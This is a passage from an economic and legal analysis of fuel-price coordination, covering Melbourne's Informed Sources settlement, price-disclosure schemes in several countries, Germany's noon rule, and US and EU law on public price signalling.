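| Margin before the jump | Margin after the jump | Profit per hour if it waits | Profit per hour if it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 14 cents | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| 1 cent | 14 cents | $400 | $1,400 |

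If the old price still leaves a margin of 5 cents, the small retailer wants to wait as long as its rivals will put up with. If the old price is close to cost, it gains nothing by waiting.

This may explain why the retailers lost control of the bargaining. According to Byrne's abstract, the leaders' attempt to raise margins while keeping the fixed day changed what retailers of different sizes stood to gain from cooperating. Margins at the bottom of the cycle rose from near zero to almost 5 cents by the middle of the period. Woolworths kept pushing for a longer delay and the leaders kept withdrawing it. The day of the jump moved from Wednesday to Thursday, Friday, Saturday and finally Monday.

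When the delay grew too long for them, the leaders let the price cycle collapse. In one case they charged less than the wholesale price for four weeks in a row. Byrne thinks these price wars both punished the retailer that had delayed and signalled that the leaders rejected its "proposal for two extra hours of delay". Drivers benefited from the dispute because, for about 18 months, some retailers were cheap while others were expensive, so shopping around saved money.

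The leaders eventually stopped relying on a fixed day. They raised prices at a few stations first, waited for rivals to match, and then raised the rest over several days. Margins at the bottom of the cycle returned to about zero, so a retailer had little to gain by holding out, as in the second row of the table. Margins at the top had risen from 10 to 15 cents at the start of the period. The average margin per litre sold ended up about 30 per cent higher than in 2007.

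Price fixers who can use a telephone coordinate price increases much faster than Melbourne's retailers did. Byrne mentioned a cartel in Quebec whose members made up to 65 calls in a day to coordinate one increase, and Australian petrol cartels of the 1990s that needed 40 to 45. In Melbourne, the retailers' pricing staff, rather than software, had to infer what rivals wanted from prices alone, and they often got it wrong.

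Wu, one of Byrne's co-authors, lists the study as a working paper. Its finding that the retailers were bargaining is an interpretation of what they charged and when, although a month of selling below cost is hard to explain as ordinary competition. The 30 per cent is a less certain measure of the platform's effect, because it compares Melbourne with its own past, and pricing in Sydney and other eastern cities changed in similar ways after 2009. Informed Sources had also been selling its service to Australian retailers since at least 2000 so, as with FuelWatch in Perth, the data were available for years before the retailers found a more profitable way to use them.

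### Hours in Melbourne, days in Perth

Perth's transition took about three years, according to Byrne and de Roos. Byrne attributes the difference to Perth's rule of one price a day, which prevented the leaders from assigning hours for price changes.

Under the rule, a Perth retailer could still wait a whole day, as Caltex did in its 2009 dispute with BP. But retailers there had to choose between following the next day and following the day after, while Melbourne's could haggle over two hours more or less. This left Perth's retailers with fewer possible deals to argue about.

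A comparison of only two cities is weak evidence. BP led alone in Perth, while Coles and BP shared the lead in Melbourne, and having two leaders could have made agreement harder regardless of the rules.

### The settlement

The ACCC settled the case in December 2015. Coles agreed to leave Informed Sources when its contract ran out and to stay out of any similar service for five years. BP, Caltex, Woolworths and 7-Eleven could stay if consumers and other organisations could get the same data at the same time. Informed Sources had to make the prices free for consumers and available to app developers on reasonable commercial terms.

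The ACCC's reasoning was sensible given the economics of the time. It expected that with Coles gone, the retailers would find it harder to signal to and monitor each other, and that drivers with good data would avoid whichever retailer raised prices first. Some years earlier, the ACCC had estimated that even a few more failed price jumps a year could noticeably lower the average price.

Neither part worked as planned. No app developer chose to use the data. PetrolSpy, an existing app, already got prices free from its users and still attracted few drivers. Several states were also about to set up their own public price boards, so a new app had little chance of attracting users.

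Informed Sources kept collecting Coles's prices after Coles stopped uploading them on 15 April 2016. That day, Informed Sources' price spotters began recording prices at about 75 Coles stations a day in Melbourne, and from mid-June they covered 98. The company took its spotters off all other stations to do this. The four remaining subscribers could therefore still see most of Coles's prices, though only once a day, while Coles lost access to theirs.

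### Why a retailer that cannot react charges more

In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Byrne and colleagues studied what followed. Their explanation starts with two sellers at opposite ends of a road and drivers spread evenly between them. Each driver buys from whichever seller is cheaper once the cost of the trip is included.

Suppose fuel costs the sellers 120 cents a litre, and driving the full length of the road costs a driver the equivalent of 8 cents a litre. Each cent of price difference then moves about 6 per cent of drivers to the cheaper seller. Profits below are in cents per litre of the two sellers' combined sales.

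| Situation | Coles's price | Rival's price | Coles's share | Coles's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 128 | 128 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Coles goes to 132, rival stays put | 132 | 128 | 25% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Coles is stuck at 132, rival responds | 132 | 130 | 37.5% | 4.5 | 6.25 |

If Coles raises its price to 132 and the rival stays at 128, Coles earns less than before. But the rival now earns most at 130, where it is still cheaper than Coles and makes more on each litre than at 128. Coles then earns 4.5, up from 4.0 before the increase.

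Coles could not have done this while it had the data. If it had seen the rival at 130, it would have wanted to drop to 129. The rival would have expected that and cut its own price in turn, until both were back at 128. A seller that cannot see or respond to its rival's price for the rest of the day is committed to its high price, so the rival can safely price just below it.

For any cost *c* and trip cost *t*, both sellers charge *c + t* when they set prices at the same time. If one has to set its price first, it charges *c + 3t/2* and the other charges *c + 5t/4*. Profits rise from *t/2* each to *9t/16* for the first seller and *25t/32* for the second.

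This doesn't require any understanding between the sellers. Each does what is best for itself given what it can see, so the competitive price itself rises. Byrne and colleagues add that the same thing can happen when the sellers are already coordinating. They also cite earlier work by the economists Brown and MacKay, who predicted higher prices when sellers use pricing algorithms that update at different speeds.

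A retailer gains by leaving, but it gains more if a rival leaves instead. In the example, Coles gains 0.5 by leaving, while its rival gains 2.25 by staying. The gain from leaving is also tiny when drivers switch easily. This may explain why no retailer left until the settlement decided which one would go.

### Margins after Coles left

The economists used Informed Sources' record of daily prices at 682 Melbourne stations from May 2015 to December 2017, about 538,000 prices in all. They left out March and April 2016, when the market was adjusting. They compared each retailer's margins at the same stage of the price cycle before and after Coles left. They adjusted for recent changes in wholesale costs, the day of the week, the month, and lasting differences between stations.

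| | Coles | BP, Caltex, Woolworths and 7-Eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Margin just after a jump (cents) | 24 → 27 | 21 → 24 |
| Margin at the bottom of the cycle (cents) | 0 → 5.5 | 0 → 1.8 |
| Average change over the cycle (cents) | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Price cuts per station in the first tenth of the cycle | 1.7 → 0.5 | No change |
| Drivers who mainly buy there | 44% → 30% | 49% → 57% |
| Estimated daily profit | +4% | +38% to +54% |

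These numbers come from the 2023 draft by Byrne and colleagues. The University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), which summarises the published article, gives the same main estimates for margins, market shares and profits.

The pattern matches the theory well. All five retailers raised their margins, Coles by the most, and Coles lost customers while its rivals gained them. Coles also began to leave its prices unchanged for days at a time and then make bigger cuts, while its rivals kept adjusting theirs daily. This is the strongest evidence, because a general rise in petrol margins would not have changed only Coles's habits.

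The size of the increase is less certain. Byrne and colleagues also calculated simple average margins for the ten months before the change and the same ten months a year later. On that measure, Coles's margin rose by about 3.5 cents and those of the other four by 1.4 to 1.8 cents, roughly half the main estimates. The simple averages don't adjust for the stage of the price cycle or recent cost changes, so they aren't necessarily better, but they show how much the estimated increase depends on the method and the months chosen.

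There was also no comparison city, because Coles left the service nationwide. Sydney's prices changed in much the same way as Melbourne's, as the theory predicts, but the same would have happened if Coles had simply decided to charge more everywhere. Coles's prices began to diverge in March 2016, a month before its contract ended. The economists suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data before it had to stop supplying its own, but they had not seen the contract.

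The figures on market shares are the weakest. They come from a survey that included 180 Melbourne drivers in 2015 and 165 in 2017. The drop in Coles's share is statistically significant. The study also reports that its rivals' shares rose by 45 per cent on average, but this average gives small sellers the same weight as big ones. 7-Eleven's share doubled because about 13 drivers named it in 2017, compared with 7 in 2015. The rivals' combined share rose from 56 to 70 per cent of drivers, an increase of about a quarter.

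The profit estimates build on those shares. The economists fitted a model of which stations drivers would choose on their usual routes, then combined it with actual margins and official fuel sales. They estimated that Melbourne's sellers made about $33 million a year in extra profit, or $24 for each household with a car. Almost all of it went to Coles's rivals. In their model, a station that raises its price by 1 per cent loses around 44 per cent of its sales, whereas earlier studies found 10 to 30 per cent. The economists attribute the larger loss to Melbourne's dense network of stations.

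Byrne and Marx had been retained by the side that brought the case, but they concluded that its settlement backfired, and that finding at least is not one their former client would have wanted.

### Would removing two retailers have worked?

The ACCC was disappointed that margins rose and that prices still jumped across the city as smoothly as before. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) offers a model of why this happened and what might have worked better.

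Prices have fallen to the bottom of the cycle, and flares have already shown what the new price should be. Each retailer now has to decide when to raise prices across its whole network. They all want prices to jump, but none of them wants to go first. These invented daily profits for a retailer fit the model's assumptions.

| Situation | Profit per day |
|---|---|
| It has raised its prices and some rivals have not | 5 |
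| Nobody has raised prices | 20 |
| A rival has raised prices and it has not | 30 |
| Everybody has raised prices | 40 |

If all the retailers can see each other, the jump comes quickly. The last one still at the old price sees that the rest have gone up and follows at once, because 40 is better than 30. The second-to-last retailer knows this, so it can go up and count on being followed almost immediately. The same reasoning applies to each earlier retailer, back to the first, which can start the chain by accepting a short spell at 5. The economists compare this to tipping over dominoes.

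The chain still works if one retailer cannot see the others' prices, as long as they can see its prices. That retailer gains nothing by waiting for a signal it would miss, so it goes first and the rest follow. Coles was in this position after the settlement, because the price spotters let the other retailers see its prices.

It breaks down if two retailers cannot see each other. Suppose each thinks the other is as likely to go up as not. Raising its price earns it 40 if the other does the same and 5 if not, an average of 22.5. Waiting earns it 30 or 20, an average of 25. Both wait, and the informed retailers have nobody to follow. If π₀ is the profit when nobody has raised prices, π₁ the profit of a retailer that goes first, π₂ that of one that has yet to follow and π₃ the profit when all have gone up, this happens when

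**π₀ − π₁ > π₃ − π₂.**

In the example, 15 is greater than 10. If going first earned 12 a day instead of 5, raising prices would average 26, and the price jump would go ahead even if two retailers couldn't see the shared prices. Removing two retailers therefore helps only if a retailer that raises its price alone loses a lot of customers.

The part of the model about a single retailer fits what happened in Melbourne. The price jump took an average of 5.57 days before Coles left and 5.60 days afterwards. Coles also went from raising its prices at about the same time as most rivals to raising them first. The chance that one of its stations raised its price the day before the main jump rose from 19 to 41 per cent, while its rivals' timing hardly changed. The economists built the model after seeing that the jumps had continued, so the steady length of the jumps is weak support for it, but its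 prediction that Coles would move into the lead is more specific.

The claim about two retailers is untested and depends on how sellers behave when they are unsure of each other. Both would earn more if both raised prices, and retailers with years of practice might trust each other to do it. The model also assumes that a retailer without the data sees no rival prices until the jump is over, but station staff can read the sign across the road. Informed Sources got around the removal of one retailer within a day, and two excluded retailers would have had a strong reason to look for another source of data.

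Apps for drivers can both help and weaken the remedy. They make it more expensive for a retailer to raise prices first, but an app that lists every station's price also lets the two excluded retailers watch each other again. Byrne and colleagues suggest that a government could keep the full list to itself and have the app show drivers only where and when to buy. A retailer could still query the app as a driver would, so the government would have to limit how much anyone could piece together from the answers.

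## When does publishing prices lower them?

The Melbourne settlement made price data available for drivers, but no app developer used the data. Other governments have shown prices to many more buyers, with mixed results. Prices fell on Italian motorways and in Israeli supermarkets, petrol margins rose in Chile, and economists disagree about the effect in Germany.

### Faster buyers and faster rivals

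A public price list helps both buyers and rivals respond to a price cut, so its effect depends on which of them it speeds up more. Suppose five neighbouring petrol stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €1,000. One of them cuts its price by a cent for a day. A share *s* of its rivals' customers switch to it, until the rivals match the cut after *h* hours. The station comes out ahead if

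0.09 × (10,000 + 40,000 × s × h/24) > 1,000,

which simplifies to **s × h > 2/3**.

In the invented figures below, a new price board quadruples the share of drivers who switch.

| Market | Drivers who switch | Rivals respond after | s × h | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rivals, before the board | 3% | 6 hours | 0.18 | No |
| Alert rivals, with the board | 12% | 6 hours | 0.72 | Yes |
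| Slow rivals, before the board | 3% | 24 hours | 0.72 | Yes |
| Slow rivals, with the board | 12% | 1 hour | 0.12 | No |

When fuel stations already watch each other's prices closely, a public price board mostly helps drivers, and price cuts become profitable. When stations are slow to react to rivals, the board helps drivers just as much, but it speeds up the stations' reactions even more, so price cuts stop being profitable. Danish concrete was an extreme case of slow rivals because its discounts were secret.

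### Petrol in Chile and Germany

Chile in 2012 and Germany in 2013 began requiring petrol stations to report their prices to a public database. The best-known studies of the two laws reached opposite conclusions.

The Chilean government extended its fuel-price website region by region, so Fernando Luco could compare stations already on the site with stations that had yet to join. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (2019), he found that disclosure raised margins by 9 per cent on average. The increase was smaller where drivers searched more.

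Germany introduced its register everywhere at once, so studies of its effect have to compare Germany with other countries. *Price Transparency Against Market Power* (Felix Montag and Christoph Winter, 2020) used petrol stations in France, where the disclosure rules did not change, as the comparison. It found that German margins fell by about 13 per cent, and by more where local radio broadcast the cheapest prices. An earlier study by Ralf Dewenter, Ulrich Heimeshoff and Hannes Lüth (2017) compared average prices in Germany with those in other European countries and found that German prices had risen.

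The French comparison is more convincing because it uses individual stations and because the radio result links the fall in margins to what drivers knew. But both studies assume that fuel prices abroad show what would have happened in Germany otherwise. Luco's comparison is safer because it stays within one country.

Concentration doesn't explain why the two countries differ. Copec sold more than half of Chile's petrol, and a handful of brands sold nearly all of it. In Germany, six companies have 84 per cent of sales, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026). Both markets are easily concentrated enough for economists to worry about coordination.

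How much sellers already knew about each other's prices may explain more. Germany's large oil companies had their station operators check and report nearby competitors' prices long before the register existed, so they were alert rivals in the table's sense. Chilean stations could read their neighbours' signs too, but the website let them follow every station in the region without sending anyone out. This difference is one of degree, and neither study measured how quickly stations noticed each other's prices before the law.

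The register may have lowered German margins at first, but stations went from one price cycle a day to seven or eight. By early 2026 they were changing prices more than 20 times a day, probably in part because of pricing software. A driver could check an app, set off for the cheapest station and arrive after its price had gone up.

### Motorway signs and supermarket baskets

From 2007, the Italian government required electronic signs on motorways that showed the fuel prices at the next four stations, so drivers didn't have to look for them. In *Price Transparency and Retail Prices*, Federico Rossi and Pradeep Chintagunta (2016) estimated the signs' effect using differences in when they went up on different stretches. A sign lowered prices by about 1 cent a litre, or roughly 20 per cent of a station's gross margin.

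The timing of the information probably helped. A driver reads the sign a few minutes before choosing where to stop, too late for a station further on to respond to that driver's decision. Without the sign, the driver would have to leave the motorway to compare prices. The few oil companies that owned the stations could already find out each other's prices easily enough. Prices still differed a good deal between neighbouring stations after the signs went up, so many drivers must have ignored them.

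A 2015 Israeli law required large supermarket chains to publish online the price of every item in every shop. In *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi (2023) compared the change in prices after the law with the change for several groups of goods that it should not have affected, such as those whose prices were already easy to find. Prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent, and the differences between shops shrank.

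Most Israeli shoppers never looked at the data, but journalists used it to publish comparisons of whole shopping baskets, which the cheap chains then quoted in their advertisements. An expensive chain therefore risked ranking badly in the next newspaper comparison. Before the law, chains could already get at least some of this information by sending staff to copy prices from a competitor's shelves. The market was also concentrated, with Shufersal well ahead of a few other chains.

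| Disclosure | Comparison | Result | Did sellers already know rivals' prices? | Did buyers use the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, petrol website | Regions that joined earlier and later | Margins up 9% | Mainly those of neighbours | Varied by area |
| Germany, petrol register | Stations in France | Margins down about 13% | Largely | Yes, through apps and radio |
| Italy, motorway signs | Stretches with and without signs | Prices down about 1 cent, or 20% of the margin | Probably | Some drivers |
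| Israel, supermarket prices | Goods the law should not have affected | Prices down 4 to 5% | In part | Mainly through the press |

The percentages measure different things. A 4 per cent cut in the price of food equals a large share of a supermarket's margin, while 9 per cent of a petrol margin is a small share of the pump price. Of the four effects, the Israeli one was therefore the largest for customers.

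### Germany's noon rule

By 2026 German drivers could look up pump prices, but the prices changed so often that drivers could hardly keep up. Prices rose sharply after the Iran war began on 28 February. According to papers accompanying a bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, some had risen far more than the price of crude oil, and the cartel office considered the number of price changes a problem. Since 1 April, the resulting law, part of the Bundestag's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket*, has allowed stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but to lower them at any time.

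Jung and colleagues, at the research institute ZEW in Mannheim and at universities in Düsseldorf and Giessen, compared the two weeks before that date with the two weeks after. They had the prices of about 15,000 stations. From each station's price before tax they subtracted the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading area, averaged over three days. They then tested whether margins shifted on 1 April, using the equation

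margin = station's usual level + weekday + β₁ × after + β₂ × trend + β₃ × (after × trend) + holidays.

"After" is 1 from 1 April onwards and 0 before. The coefficient β₁ measures the jump in margins when the rule began, and β₃ measures any change in their trend. The holiday terms matter because Easter fell in the first week of the new rule.

| Fuel | Jump in margin (cents a litre) | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
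|---|---|---|
| Petrol (E5) | 5.7 | 3.2 to 8.3 |
| Diesel | 2.3 | −2.6 to 7.3 |

Other versions of the equation give petrol increases of 5.9 and 6.4 cents. In the day-by-day estimates, the increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, then settled slightly below 6. For diesel, the interval includes both zero and the full petrol estimate, so we can't tell whether the rule left diesel margins unchanged or raised them as much as petrol margins.

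### What else happened in April

The rule applied to every station in Germany from the same day, so the study had no untreated group. It therefore assumes that, without the rule, margins would have continued as they had in the previous two weeks, which is a strong assumption about fuel prices during a war. The problem is clearest for diesel, whose margin varied over a range of about 20 cents even before the rule.

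Petrol margins had been much steadier, staying within about 2 cents of their level just before the rule started, and they rose as soon as it did. This is evidence that the rule caused the increase. But the average pump price did not visibly jump on 1 April. Margins may have risen partly because wholesale petrol got cheaper and stations were slow to pass the saving on, as they often are. The researchers' own summary, ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), adds that petrol prices had responded to the war more slowly than diesel prices. They might have caught up somewhat in April even without the rule.

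The noon rule was also only one of three measures that took effect that day. Another put the cartel authorities in a stronger position to act against abusively high prices, according to *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), the German federal government's reply to questions about the package. That measure should have held margins down, so the noon rule itself may have raised them by more than the study found.

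The second estimate comes from *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, a working paper listed by RWI, an economic research institute in Essen. It uses a Bayesian structural time series model, which estimates how prices normally move and forecasts what they would have been without the rule. The difference between the forecast and the actual price is the estimated effect. The paper found that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents and had no discernible effect on diesel.

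The two petrol estimates are further apart than they look. Jung and colleagues measured margins before tax, and a 6-cent increase in the margin adds about 7 cents to the pump price once 19 per cent value-added tax is included. If the RWI figure refers to the pump price, it corresponds to an increase of only about 4 cents before tax. Both estimates are still clearly above zero, but they cover the same event in the same country, so anything else that raised German petrol prices in early April could have biased both.

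### Why one increase a day might raise prices

Stations can cut a price within minutes, but after noon they cannot raise it until the next day. They therefore have reason to add a safety margin to the noon price in case wholesale prices rise or the afternoon is busy. This incentive is strongest when costs are volatile, as they were in April 2026, so the rule may raise prices less in calmer times. Jung and colleagues also cite a theoretical paper by Philipp Denter (2026), which found that such a rule may raise expected average prices.

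The rule may also make it easier for stations to raise prices together. In Melbourne, retailers fought for years over who could wait a few hours before following an increase. A German station can no longer wait, as a hypothetical example shows. Two stations together sell 1,000 litres an hour. Each makes 10 cents a litre at the low price and 15 cents at the high price. If their prices are equal, each sells 500 litres an hour. Otherwise, the cheaper station sells 800 and the other 200.

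Before the rule, if one station raised its price, the other could stay low for half an hour and then follow. It earned €40 in that half hour, compared with €37.50 if it had raised its price immediately, so each station preferred the other to go first. Under the noon rule, a station that stays low at noon can't raise its price until the next noon. Its rival cuts its price back after half an hour, and the station earns €1,215 over the day, compared with €1,800 if both had raised their prices and kept them there. A station that raises its price alone loses only €10 in the half hour before it can cut it. So both raise their prices at noon, without needing a leader or an agreement.

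German prices are highest from noon until about 4 p.m., then fall, and are lowest from about 7 a.m. until the next noon, so stations are evidently still undercutting each other. The working paper listed by RWI also found that stations passed on most of a fuel tax cut of 16.7 cents a litre in May, which its abstract calls consistent with a competitive market. The safety margin therefore explains the increase at least as well as coordination does, and neither study tried to separate the two.

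The law did make the timing of price peaks predictable, as promised. Prices now peak once a day at a known hour instead of seven or eight times, and anyone who can fill up in the morning can avoid the peak. But someone on a long journey who needs fuel at 1 p.m. pays a larger premium for bad timing than before.

Margins rose most at small and independent stations. At chains with 400 or more stations, the increase was about 0.8 cents smaller. Jung and colleagues suggest that the big companies held back because they feared the cartel office. Alternatively, independents may have previously won customers by following price increases late, which the rule now prevents. Compared with the west, the increase was 1.2 cents larger in the south and 0.7 to 0.9 cents larger in the east, although the paper's introduction describes the eastern effect as weaker or absent.

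Oddly, though, just over two thirds of the independents surveyed by their trade association favoured abolishing the rule completely, as dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reported in August. The extra margin may have disappeared after April, or they may have lost customers. Two weeks of margin data, without sales figures, can't show which explanation is right.

### Showing only the cheaper half

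Germany took the idea from Austria, which has allowed price increases only at noon since 2011. Austria's public register shows only the cheaper half of the stations in an area, whereas Germany's shows all of them.

This gives an Austrian station a reason to cut its price that a German one lacks. If ten stations serve a town and drivers choose from a list of the five cheapest, they don't see the sixth. Cutting its price by one cent might put that station back on the list. In Germany, where all ten are listed, the same cut would only move it from sixth place to fifth.

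Hiding the prices of the more expensive half of stations does little to stop stations from policing each other, because a station that undercuts the rest still appears on the list. It could make price leadership harder, though. BP led Perth's price increases with as few as 12 stations. Those stations would have disappeared from an Austrian-style list as soon as they raised their prices, and BP's competitors would have had to look for the increases on the road.

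The evidence from Austria does not show whether this works. Jung and colleagues call it inconclusive, with no clear effect on average prices, and cite a theoretical paper by Martin Obradovits (2014) on how the rule may backfire. The German consumer federation vzbv was more hopeful in its comments on the German bill, citing a 2021 evaluation by researchers at Hohenheim and Sydney that found a short-term effect. Both views could be right if the rule lowered prices for a while and the effect then faded. Austria also introduced its limits on price increases and its partial list in the same year, so their effects are hard to separate.

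### The campaign against the rule

The noon rule soon lost support. The German government's first review found that stations now changed prices only six or seven times a day but that fuel had probably not become cheaper (Autohaus, *12-Uhr-Regel*). In September, the state of Schleswig-Holstein brought the rule before the Bundesrat, which represents the states (dpa-AFX, *Kritik an Spritpreisregel*, 2026).

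The dispute continued after the September debate. On 4 December the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reported that most participants in a round table at the economics ministry had called for the rule to be abolished. The law requires an evaluation after one year. By then researchers should have data from calmer months, and could compare German stations with those in neighbouring countries, as Montag and Winter did.

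### Britain's Fuel Finder

Britain started its own price board, Fuel Finder, in 2026. Petrol stations must register and report any price change within 30 minutes. A private contractor, VE3, runs the public database, and apps and websites can use its prices. The government introduced the scheme to strengthen competition, after the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied the market in 2023.

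In August, the CMA (2026) estimated that 97 per cent of stations had registered, accounting for 99 per cent of the fuel sold. It had sent 1,166 letters to retailers and issued compliance notices for 53 sites, but had not fined anyone. It had mainly checked whether stations were registered, and VE3 had not yet referred any station to it for failing to report prices.

The CMA was still worried about "sustained high margins". It found no evidence that retailers had changed their pricing strategies to profit from the war, but it criticised most of them for pricing passively, which roughly means following competitors instead of trying to undercut them. Some had also been slow to pass on falls in the wholesale price of diesel. It is too early to judge Fuel Finder by these margins, because the CMA's *Enhanced road fuel monitoring report* (2026) covers them only up to the end of June, a few months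 after the scheme began and in the middle of an oil shock.

Passive pricing makes the outcome hard to predict. If retailers are content to match each other, a database updated every half hour helps them do it faster. The CMA is relying on drivers to use the scheme, and says it works better the more of them do. The Chilean results are consistent with that, but enforcement has so far concentrated on registering stations, which doesn't by itself get drivers to compare prices.

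### Which conditions matter most

The evidence is strongest that publishing prices lowers them when buyers act on the information. In Chile, margins rose less where drivers searched more, and in Germany they fell more where radio stations read out prices. Both results come from comparisons within a country, so they don't depend on Chile and Germany being alike in other ways. Still, drivers who search more tend to live in places with more fuel stations, which may account for some of the difference. The example of the Israeli press suggests that a few people can do the searching for everyone else, provided sellers care about the publicity. Buyers' searching may come too late to lower prices if sellers have already learned to coordinate, as Perth's had by 2015.

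The next condition is that sellers already know each other's prices, so they learn little from publication. This fits Danish concrete very well and German petrol fairly well. It fits Chile only if the website let stations follow each other's prices much faster, which nobody has measured. I expect this condition to hold up, but the evidence for it comes from comparing a handful of countries and industries that differ in many other ways.

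Concentration explains surprisingly little about when publishing prices lowers them. All four disclosure laws applied to concentrated markets, yet prices or margins fell in most of them. These cases can't show what would happen in a market with twenty sellers, so the number of sellers may still matter.

Timing may matter as much as any of these. Italian drivers could act on a price within minutes, while Danish builders saw prices months late. The noon rule made prices easier to follow but probably raised them, at least at first, because it restricted how stations could respond to each other. A government that wants lower prices therefore has to consider how, and how soon, its rules let sellers act on the published prices.

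## When is signalling prices in public illegal?

A seller in the United States may read its rivals' public prices and match them, even if every seller ends up charging more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all three words as requiring an agreement. Parallel prices alone do not prove one, because sellers who watch each other can reach the same price without agreeing on it. In *Brooke Group* (1993) the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

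This rule stops many cases early. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and a judge can dismiss one that doesn't before the plaintiffs see the sellers' internal documents. To reach a trial, the plaintiffs then usually need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the sellers acted independently.

### When a signal becomes evidence

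Sellers can form an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding among other things that they set a minimum ticket price for later showings of their films. The letter listed all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same demands. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had discussed the demands with each other.

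Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". Examples include messages between rivals and a price increase that would have lost money unless the others followed. A public statement is stronger evidence if it makes the speaker's conduct depend on a rival's, and if customers and investors have little use for it. The airlines' linked fares and footnote designators had both features.

Such a statement may still not be enough. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow Delta than lead. About two weeks later Delta announced a $15 fee, and AirTran matched it within days. Passengers sued, and a judge let the case proceed in 2010 but ruled for the airlines in 2017. Delta had just merged with Northwest, which already charged for a first bag, so it had an independent reason for the fee.

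### Invitations that nobody accepts

If a rival ignores an offer to raise prices, there is no agreement and section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned his counterpart at Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise their fares by 20 per cent. Braniff's president recorded the call and gave it to the government. The Department of Justice had to sue for attempted monopolisation under section 2, which was possible only because the two airlines together dominated Dallas–Fort Worth airport.

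The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Commission counts an invitation to collude as a violation even if the rival refuses, and has applied this to earnings calls. It brought a case against Valassis, one of only two US publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, which told analysts in 2004 that it would stop trying to win market share if its rival left its customers alone, and would otherwise go back to cutting prices. The Commission argued that investors did not need so much detail. In 2010 it brought a similar case against U-Haul, whose chairman had said on a call that the company would hold its higher truck rental rates for a while to see whether Budget matched them.

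Both companies settled, so no court tested the theory. A first offence normally leads to an order to stop, without a fine. The FTC Act also exempts airlines, as Modi points out in *Reaching Colluding Altitude*. The Department of Transportation has a similar power over airlines, and Modi argues that it should use that power against pricing algorithms.

### Should tacit coordination be illegal?

The lawyer Donald Turner gave the classic defence of the agreement requirement in 1962. He argued that a court could stop tacit coordination only by setting prices itself or by ordering sellers to behave irrationally and ignore their rivals. Baker later repeated this argument about the airlines. Turner thought it would be better to break up the most concentrated industries.

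Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to coordinate, and that following a rival's price increase amounts to accepting an offer. He argued that the threat of damages could therefore deter this coordination as it deters secret cartels. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow later added that the present rule protects the wrong sellers, because coordinating without talking is easiest in markets with two or three sellers. Those sellers can do the most harm while leaving the least evidence of an agreement.

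A court could fine sellers for coordinating without telling them how to price, which weakens the argument about irrational orders. But the fine would require an estimate of the competitive price. Even with Perth's detailed price record, estimates of the extra margin varied widely with the baseline. A retailer would have struggled to work out in advance which Thursday price was lawful. Posner came to accept this objection. As a judge in the *Text Messaging* case (2015), he ruled for four mobile phone companies and wrote that banning tacit collusion would turn antitrust law into something like the price regulation of public utilities.

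A middle course is to ban practices that make coordination easier, as in the second count against the airlines. The FTC tried this under section 5 against four makers of a petrol additive, who gave customers more notice of price increases than their contracts required. An appeals court overturned the order in 1984, holding that without an agreement, the FTC needed evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or of the lack of a legitimate business reason. Most announcements have some plausible business reason, so this test is hard to meet.

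### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". In 1972 the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do, but it may not influence them or reveal its plans to them through direct or indirect contact.

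Public announcements do not fit easily into this definition. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), producers announced their prices to customers every quarter, and the trade press quickly spread them. The Court held that the announcements were not an infringement in themselves, because a producer announcing a price could not be sure what the others would do. It also held that parallel prices proved a concerted practice only if there was no other plausible explanation, and its own experts found that the structure of the market was a plausible explanation.

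The European Commission considered the problem again in a case about container shipping. Since 2009, carriers had published "general rate increases" on their websites and in the trade press, usually three to five weeks ahead. A typical announcement gave a route, a date and an increase in dollars per container, but not the full new price. The carrier could still change or drop the increase. The Commission was concerned that the announcements were of little use to customers, while carriers could use them to test each other's intentions.

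In July 2016 it accepted commitments from 14 carriers, to run for three years from that December:

- They would stop announcing increases as a bare amount or percentage.
- Any published price would include at least the five main parts of the total, such as the base rate and the fuel charge.
- The published price would be a binding maximum while it was valid.
- They would publish it no more than 31 days before it took effect.

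The carriers could still discuss future prices with customers in individual negotiations. They admitted no infringement, so the decision did not settle whether the announcements had been illegal.

The commitments follow much the same principle as the US airline decrees, that a seller may announce a price if buyers can use it. They are looser in one respect, because the announced price binds the carrier only as a maximum. A carrier could announce a high price, wait to see whether rivals did the same, and give discounts if they didn't. The airline decrees, by contrast, made an airline put the higher fare on sale and risk losing passengers.

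### Australia's ban

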